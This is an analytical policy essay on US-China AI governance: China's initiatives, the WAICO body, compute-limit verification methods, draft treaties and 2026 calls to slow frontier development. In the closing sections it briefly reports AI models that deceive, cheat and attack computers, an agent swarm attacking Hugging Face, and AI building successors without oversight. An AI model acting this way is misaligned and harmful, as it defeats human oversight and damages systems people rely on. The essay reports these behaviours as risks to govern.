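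China has set out its terms in two documents. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Both favour equal participation, respect for sovereignty, wider access to technology and a central role for the UN, and the Initiative opposes exclusive groups. Neither proposes foreign inspectors or a limit on training.

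Under the Initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. In a treaty, this right could mean equal limits or an equal chance to catch up, and the two can conflict. The same cap on training compute for every country, set near today's largest runs, would be equal but would keep China behind. A higher cap for China would let it catch up, but the US Senate would be unlikely to approve such a treaty.

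Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal seat where governments set AI standards. Washington would give up little by granting this. Chinese negotiators helped write the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, and China signed both.

In Chinese usage, sovereignty means that each state decides what AI may do on its territory and that foreign suppliers obey its laws. A safety treaty would lose nothing by leaving Chinese censorship alone, since rules about pathogens or runaway agents do not depend on what a chatbot says about politics. Inspection is a harder problem because, on a strict view of sovereignty, each government would police its own companies and report the results, much as Gromyko proposed for atomic energy in 1946. China has already accepted more than that by letting foreign inspectors visit its chemical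 plants.

Access to technology would require the largest concession from the United States. The Initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that Chinese officials use for sanctions and export controls. A treaty could meet this term with a timetable for easing the chip controls, or with computing time and training for poorer countries, along the lines of the Montreal Protocol's fund. The second option might win votes at the UN, but it would not help Chinese companies such as Alibaba obtain restricted chips. TC260 now classes export controls as a safety risk, so Chinese negotiators could also argue that a safety treaty has to address them.

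A central role for the UN could mean that every member helps write the treaty, or only that every member may join once it is written. The Trump administration would reject the first arrangement, but the second might satisfy Beijing, which has held AI talks with Washington outside the UN and founded its own organisation.

The term on exclusive groups would rule out arrangements such as the network of safety institutes, if members kept sharing tests only among themselves. It would also make it harder to penalise countries that stay out. China joined the Montreal Protocol even though its members restricted trade with non-members, so it may object less to such penalties when it is a member.

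China might join an accord without getting all of these terms. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without getting the disarmament steps it had asked for, and accepted the Lima statement despite the chip controls, but neither agreement required it to give up much. It would probably refuse a limit on training unless it got access to chips.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 Shanghai conference, and Xi promoted it at that autumn's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. No government announced that it would join until July 16, 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

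AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, which gave the new body some legitimacy. By November the body had 38 founding members. That month the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement, making China the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

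Safety is one of WAICO's tasks, but not its first priority. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In November Beijing named cooperation and help for developing countries as the organisation's priorities. TC260 describes a larger role for WAICO, as an authoritative platform where countries can align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

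Reuters and Xinhua reported the signing but did not give WAICO's voting rules or the number of ratifications the agreement needs to come into force. Neither mentioned any power to demand information from governments or companies. WAICO's published aims are to promote and coordinate, and nothing in them suggests that it could inspect a data centre. China was the first to approve the agreement and was still preparing for full operations in November, so WAICO had probably not begun its formal work by then.

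The voting rules will affect how much China can control. If members decide by majority and each has one vote, China will need 19 of the other 37 to vote with it. If they decide by consensus, China will be able to block any proposal, as the United States can at the OECD. China will have a lot of influence under either rule, as the host country and the member with by far the strongest AI industry.

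Some governments treat joining WAICO as compatible with ties to the United States. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join WAICO, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration. These countries can get training and open-weight models from China, and investment and chips from the United States.

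With its present members, WAICO could not host a frontier safety accord. China is the only reported signatory with a company near the frontier, so a limit on training would restrict only Chinese developers, which Beijing could do without an international organisation. WAICO might be more useful to China as a place to draft a text that members could then take to the UN, much as the G20 took up the OECD's principles in 2019. Washington would then object to a Chinese draft for the same reason Beijing would object to an American one.

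### What does Beijing want?

Some observers think China is sincere about AI safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, argued this in a *Time* article, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", and has proposed shared red lines and emergency plans as ways to cooperate, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The three frameworks support his view, as does Xi's statement in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The ruling party also has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls, since it dislikes any power outside its own control.

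According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on CAC's website that the second framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. CAC probably published the commentary deliberately, though that does not necessarily mean it agrees with it.

China has no binding test for catastrophic risk, which counts against this reading. So does a late-2025 report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. That ranking may be out of date, since Chinese officials were citing real incidents by the following summer.

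Others, including several American specialists in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, think China uses AI governance mainly to gain influence. Konstantinos Komaitis thinks Beijing works through the UN to bend international rules towards state control and to position itself as the voice of developing countries. Kenton Thibaut links this influence to sales, since Huawei offers governments complete AI packages, often with finance and training in Chinese approaches to regulation. On this view, WAICO is a way for China to win the votes of governments that buy its AI.

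Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Melanie Hart, a China specialist, told Axios that Beijing had used the Biden-era talks mainly to learn about the United States, and often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). Hart is only partly right about the delegations, because the one in Geneva was led by a diplomat but included officials from China's science and industry ministries.

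The view that China is seeking influence abroad explains the Action Plan and WAICO well. It explains less well the warnings China gives its own people, which win it no votes at the UN. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a guide to the dangers of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent whose mascot is a lobster. The manual passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

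A country can seek influence and still be sincere. Britain wanted prestige from the Bletchley summit and was also worried about frontier AI. The United States is trying to sell its complete AI packages abroad, and few people take this as evidence that American officials are insincere about biological weapons.

A third possibility is that Chinese agencies want different things. In February 2025 research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) finds that CnAISDA brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning their ambition into influence. The agencies with real power have other jobs. CAC controls content, the state planning commission promotes AI across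 the economy, the foreign ministry runs the talks, and the Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats.

Disagreement among officials best explains this pattern. In September 2025 a committee guided by CAC made preventing loss of control a national principle, and within months a think tank close to the state was calling it a fairly low priority. A government with one settled view would probably not have produced both. But people can overuse this explanation, because officials in any large government disagree, and Xi could end the argument by ordering a binding rule. He has not, which suggests the leadership takes the danger seriously enough to plan for it, but not enough to slow its companies down.

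| What Chinese officials say | What China has done |
|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Issued guidelines for agents, but no compulsory test for loss of control |
| Export controls and other barriers harm AI cooperation | Restricted exports of rare earths and, by October 2026, of some AI |
| The UN should have the central role | Voted for the UN's scientific panel, but founded WAICO outside the UN |
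| Countries should not form exclusive groups | Invited all countries to join WAICO |
| Governments should study norms for catastrophic risks | Funded tests for such risks, but left companies free to ignore them |

The United States would not do much better in a table like this. GCSP notes that the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release, but only if the developer agrees, and that it explicitly rejects licensing. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed American executives' idea of slowing down as fearmongering, and that Trump then sided with Beijing against them that September.

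The three readings lead to different expectations. If China mainly wants influence, it should keep producing declarations and avoid rules that place any burden on its own companies. If its agencies are divided, progress should depend on which of them sends people to the talks, as Hart also suggests. If it is sincere about catastrophic risk, it should eventually require developers to test for dangerous abilities before they publish a model's weights. Such a rule would be hard to explain as a bid for influence, because it would slow China's most successful AI exports and earn it little goodwill among the countries that use them for free.

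## How compliance could be checked, 2023 to 2026

A government cannot rely on inspecting finished models to check whether a rival is keeping a limit on AI training, because a developer that broke the limit could keep its model secret. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking the chips instead, and much of the later work builds on that idea.

Under Shavit's proposal, firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the saved copies and ask the developer which recorded run had produced each one. A copy that matched no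 record, or that came from a run over the limit, would reveal a violation.

Random sampling lets an inspector check relatively few chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and used 29,000 of them in a forbidden run. An inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 29,000. But the inspector can sample only known chips. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and described the design as a set of open problems rather than a finished system.

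### How big is a forbidden run?

If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a developer would need about 290,000 chips to reach it in a hundred days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100, and averages 40% of peak because it is idle part of the time until data arrives. The run would then take 10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15), or 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, and a hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

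A run a tenth that size needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. A developer can also make a run easier to hide by training more slowly. Spreading the same computation over 300 days instead of 100 takes only a third as many chips, though rivals will have advanced by the time the run ends.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the estimate cited earlier for language models, a developer could match the original model with much less hardware:

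| Time since the limit was set | Compute for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 2 years 3 months | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 4 years 5 months | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |

The table assumes that chips do not improve, and faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Governments could keep lowering the limit from 10^27 to prevent developers from legally training ever more capable models beneath it, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites.

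Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate the cluster size below which each detection method stops working. For satellites, their estimate is roughly 10,000 H100s. After a little over three years at the eight-month rate, the run in this example would need only that many chips. The draft agreements they compare forbid runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A developer could exceed the lowest limit in 100 days with about 290 chips.

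### The main methods

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether the declared runs happened as described, and whether the same chips did anything else. No single method establishes all three.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or diverted chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | Partial company and export records, but no international register |
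| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little from satellites; more from power companies' records | Researchers already find data centres this way |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment at known sites | Layout, hardware and possibly models | Long used for weapons, untried for AI training |
| Records and partial reruns | False accounts of declared runs | Training methods, unless a neutral site does the rerun | Research prototypes |
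| Devices on chips | Undeclared work | Potentially everything the chip does | Some security features exist; secure meters are only proposed |
| Devices on cables and power supplies | Undeclared work or exports of data | Little, if the design works | Power sensors are prototypes; the network device is only a specification |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Any violation that insiders know about | Whatever the insider reveals | Ready to set up; no international scheme |

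### Counting chips

A register is easiest to keep for new chips, because few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for three runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, which would still be enough for one such run.

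Smuggled chips would make it awkward for Beijing to join a register, because declaring them would mean admitting that Chinese companies had got round American law, and leaving them out would make its declaration false. An accord would probably need an amnesty for chips that a country declared on joining. The accord would also have to cover Huawei's chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories.

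The United States currently struggles to track the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, attributes this largely to the Bureau of Industry and Security's small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which IAPS thinks would not fully close the gap.

IAPS also sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods for a later treaty. One such method is inspecting data centres by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates it as relatively established and invasive only while officials set it up. But Beijing may distrust any method that Washington first developed to enforce controls against China.

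### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A building for 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but has cooling equipment that is unusual for its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks much like that of an ordinary building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. A government could check every one of these, but not every site that draws a hundredth as much, because there are at least 10,000 such data centres and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

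The 400-megawatt site in the example is 40 times the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, which is 10 megawatts. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked to conceal it.

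A developer could also divide the training among many sites. Thirty sites with fewer than 10,000 chips each would be enough for the run in the example, if the developer could keep them working together efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create. It concedes that a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

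Electricity records can help locate a site but are much worse at showing what it is being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and other scientific work also use a lot of power for long periods, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Software that combined power with other signals identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. The Chinese state also owns the country's main grid companies, so Washington would want its own meters.

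### Inspections and records

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the machines, compare them with the register and confirm that a hall that should be switched off stays off. But they could not tell what a running chip was doing just by looking at it.

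To check a limit, inspectors could have part of the training repeated:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model, along with the data and settings that produced the next version.
2. For each saved file, the developer gives the inspector a hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash does not reveal what is in the file, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash.
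3. After the run, the inspector picks a few intervals between saved versions at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the developer's files.

If the files are genuine, they also show how much compute the run used. Deciding whether two results match is difficult because tiny rounding differences build up when thousands of chips work together. *OVIG* (2026) explains that an exact repeat is hard to achieve on systems built for speed, so it accepts small differences, up to a boundary found by experiment. Checking a whole run from the beginning is harder still. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two honest runs with different random starting values produce different but equally valid models, so a checker can judge only whether the result looks like the product of a genuine run. Any tolerance for honest variation also makes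 some cheating possible.

Cryptographic proofs could let inspectors confirm that a calculation took place without repeating it or seeing the data. *OVIG* describes them as still too costly and difficult for routine use in training large models.

Good records of one run do not rule out another on the same chips, so inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why a power meter is of limited help. The inspector sees only the total energy used, while the operator controls the number formats and clock speeds, which affect how much energy each operation takes. Even a tamper-proof meter therefore cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

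More detailed sensors may do better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing to an Nvidia H200 chip. Researchers can compare these measurements with the work the chip's operator has declared. The equipment came from Amodo Design, a company that makes such sensors. The test is useful, but it covered only one chip and is far from a system that could monitor 290,000.

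### Devices on chips and cables

A secure meter inside each chip could count its operations directly. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which would let the chip run only while it had a valid allowance. The blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. H100s already have counters for operations and network traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist a government that wanted to falsify the numbers.

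Nobody has built a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Even on the faster schedule of five and a half years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 300-fold if it halved every eight months. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

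Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. It would hash the data going in and out and send the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter would let the operator see exactly what the inspector received. The inspector could later choose hashes at random and have the operator supply the matching data to a secure facility, where software would check the data without showing it to the inspector. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

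This device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training run itself. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. A hidden signal carrying 1,000 bytes a second would take almost 90 years to send it. Somebody could still walk out with a disk or install another cable, so inspectors would also have to watch the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

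### People who know

A secret run on this scale would need many engineers, and any of them might report it. If 500 people know and each has a one in 200 chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people, it falls to 22%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose loyal staff and monitor them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. They are harder to arrange legally, because a Chinese or American engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could be prosecuted for espionage. Each government would have to promise not to punish people who used an agreed, confidential channel, and the channel would have to be narrow enough that nobody could use it to pass on trade secrets. Inspectors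 could also interview staff, though a well-prepared liar might deceive them.

### How much certainty is enough?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features on chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that a determined state could currently get round the technical layers.

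An imperfect check can still change a government's decision. Suppose Washington is 60% confident that Beijing is keeping a limit, and uses a method that would catch a violation half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds no violation, Washington's confidence should rise to 75%, the threshold in the earlier stag hunt example. To reach 75% from 40%, it would need a method that catches almost four violations in five. Several weaker methods can together achieve this if they do not all fail for the same reason. The main danger is a hidden data centre, which would defeat the register, the inspections and every device on declared chips.

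### China's objections and the H20 dispute

American officials would learn from inspections how much computing power China has, where it is and which companies are short of it. They could use that information to tighten export controls or, in a war, to choose targets. Chinese developers have less to fear from the theft of models whose weights they have already published, but their training methods, chip supplies and military projects are still secret.

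American-designed hardware is a separate problem, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, which are hidden ways for outsiders to access or control a chip. CAC cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to track their location. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they contained no kill switches or spyware.

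CAC published no technical evidence, and it may also have wanted to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips, as it reportedly did that September. But its suspicion had some basis. A Senate bill introduced that May would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some server shipments to catch smugglers.

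A meter that reports a chip's activity to foreign inspectors is technically close to what CAC accused Nvidia of installing, except that both governments would have agreed to it. Beijing would still have to trust that the meter did nothing else, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Washington would have the same worry about meters in Huawei's chips.

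*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to checks built into chips is persuading countries to adopt them, not technical feasibility. The H20 dispute supports the point about adoption, but the lack of any prototype of a secure meter suggests that technical feasibility is also a serious obstacle.

### American objections

American officials worry a great deal that China would cheat. When asked in 2025 about a pause in dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Cankaya and colleagues quote the remark as evidence that the question is contested. Inspections could help answer it, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept them unless the United States did too.

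American developers have more to lose from inspectors than Chinese ones do, because they keep the weights of their best models secret. A stolen copy would help a rival far more than the distillation that Washington already complains about. Some of these developers also work for the military and intelligence agencies, sometimes with the same models they sell to the public.

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress gave the president the power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI treaty would probably make the treaty easier to get through the Senate. But China would want the same right, and each side could then close the sites that the other most wanted to see.

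The Trump administration's rejection of global governance would rule out an international inspectorate for now, but the United States and China might still be able to check each other's compliance.

### Equipment both sides could trust

Harack and colleagues propose relying on sensors or network devices instead of the most complicated chips. These devices can be much simpler than AI processors, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory, with engineers from both watching each step. Each side could then take apart randomly chosen devices to confirm that they matched the design. Harack and colleagues think the first devices might need only several months of focused work, while new features on AI chips would take years.

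They also propose a neutral data centre, which both countries would build and guard. Developers would send it encrypted records, and it would repeat parts of their training or run tests on their models. The governments would see only whether the developer had passed, not the data itself. The site would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, so it would need better security than any existing AI company has. Harack and colleagues believe such a system could make rules for data centres verifiable within about five years, if governments made a serious effort. Their estimate is recent, and most of the system has not yet been built.

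Some Chinese researchers support this kind of work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues for records that show any tampering and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Dong writes that such proofs are already possible. This is true for smaller calculations, but the proofs are not yet practical for a frontier training run.

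*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from November by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It divides the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some are much more mature than others. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can work on the problem together, but it does not commit either government to opening a data centre to inspectors.

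Early work on verification would be useful even if no treaty were in sight. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the difficulties of checking AI chips could fall to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only if governments develop the methods and set up a partial system in advance. If they wait for a crisis to create the political will, they may have no tested equipment to install.

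### Agreements that need little checking

Many agreements could work without these systems. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could already verify a joint project to which each contributed money or chips, because the members would help run it. Countries could also share knowledge about AI risks, if they accepted that the recipient might misuse it.

The incident channel needs no inspectors either. A government that hid an incident would break its promise, but the other side would be no worse off than it was without the agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States left chip controls out of the proposal when it made it in September 2026.

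*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. Governments can sign a general pledge without checks only because it requires them to give up so little.

Rules on publishing weights would be among the easiest to check. If both countries agreed not to release models that could help someone make a pathogen, each could test the other's open-weight models, as AISI already does, but only after release. This rule would mainly restrict Chinese companies, so Beijing would probably want a concession in return that it could also check, such as outside tests of closed American models before release.

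A very high ceiling on training would also be fairly easy to police. A run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would need 2.9 million of the chips in the example and about four gigawatts of power. Those chips would provide more computing power than China's estimated total at the end of 2025. But better algorithms would weaken this ceiling, as they would any other.

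## Draft treaties and calls to slow down, 2025 to 2026

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, have written the detailed draft treaties on frontier AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), after noticing that many experts wanted an international agreement but few had tried to draft one. It would impose a worldwide ban on training AI with more than an agreed amount of compute, and borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

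The later proposals differ widely, as four from 2025 show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would pause a model's development only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt to progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on what AI must never do.

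| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Who enforces it | States outside | What China gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Large models that fail an audit | A compute level triggers audits; unacceptable risk triggers a pause | A network of AI safety institutes | Incentives to join | The same rules as the United States |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | 10^24 FLOP | A coalition led by the United States and China | Pressure from sanctions up to force | Joint leadership |
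| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any state's bid for AI dominance | Each rival's own judgement | Rivals, through sabotage | No treaty to join | A way to stop an American breakthrough |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | The most dangerous uses and abilities | For governments to settle by the end of 2026 | For governments to settle | Not covered | A part in choosing the red lines |

### A halt or a conditional pause

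Scher and colleagues propose a very low limit on training runs, banning any above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would also have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unmonitored, would need about five years at 40% of its peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have banned training a model that is now two years old. People could still use existing models that are safe.

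Better algorithms erode any fixed limit, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This closes the loophole on paper, but governments would have to police ideas, and a researcher can test a better training method on a handful of chips that no inspector would count. The draft would also require China to stop its scientists from publishing in a field where they are doing well.

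The penalties for non-members make sense only if both the United States and China join. Together, they could credibly threaten almost any other country that tried to build superintelligence. Without China, the same clause would mean the United States threatening force against a nuclear-armed state.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they offer the draft as a guide for research and policy. This defence is reasonable, because a government that suddenly wanted a halt after a disaster would have little time to write an agreement, and a draft that already covers chips, research and outsiders would save some time. But the defence does not explain why either government would want a halt before a disaster.

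The conditional treaty would require much less of governments at first. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and how they run their companies. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

China does not belong to the existing network of institutes, and the American member, CAISI, has no power to stop a model's release. The institutes would also have to agree on which risks are unacceptable, and governments promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for such risks but never did. The treaty therefore postpones that decision, the hardest one, until somebody has built a dangerous model and has the most to lose by stopping.

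Scholefield and colleagues respond in part by combining steps governments could take immediately with a structure that can change as research advances. This addresses the shortage of agreed tests fairly well. It does less to address the obstacles to China's participation, since China would need to give one of its institutes real authority over companies before it could take part as an equal.

### Threats and red lines

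Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. States would also keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

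The theory works only if the saboteur notices the project in time, can tell it apart from ordinary AI development and is sure that an attack would work. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but American companies improve their models every few months, and no single improvement is obviously the one that would justify a war. A cyberattack also might not delay a company for long if the company keeps copies of its work elsewhere. Mistakes would be very dangerous, since the target of a strike on a data centre might retaliate with weapons of its own.

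Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and that the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual deterrence, whether or not they choose it. The events of 2026 give this only weak support. American developers announced that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, which is close to what should provoke a rival if they are right, yet no case of China sabotaging them is publicly known. However, sabotage could have gone unreported, and Beijing may not believe the announcements.

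Another reason threats of sabotage can't replace a treaty is that they only work if the rival's data centres stay visible and vulnerable, and the rival has good reason to hide and protect them. Both states would probably end up wanting some agreement about inspections or locations, which would make up most of a treaty.

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched at the UN on September 22, 2025. It gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement with robust enforcement. The call can be criticised for leaving governments to choose both the red lines and the definitions that make them enforceable. But a text that fixed every definition would have attracted fewer signatures, and the list that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024 already offers candidates for the red lines. Less than four weeks before the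 deadline, governments have not agreed on any such red lines, and Washington opposes global governance of AI.

### From a contingency plan to a slowdown

In 2026, more of the pressure for an agreement came from AI companies. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

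Employees of several companies followed on July 28 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's. The letter had more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

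The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it in similarly conditional terms. In the statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future".

Within seven weeks, Amodei thought that point had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now, both because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it did more of the work of building new AI, and because a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars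 of damage.

Amodei had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models, by contrast, can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so there is now something to study. The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
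2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

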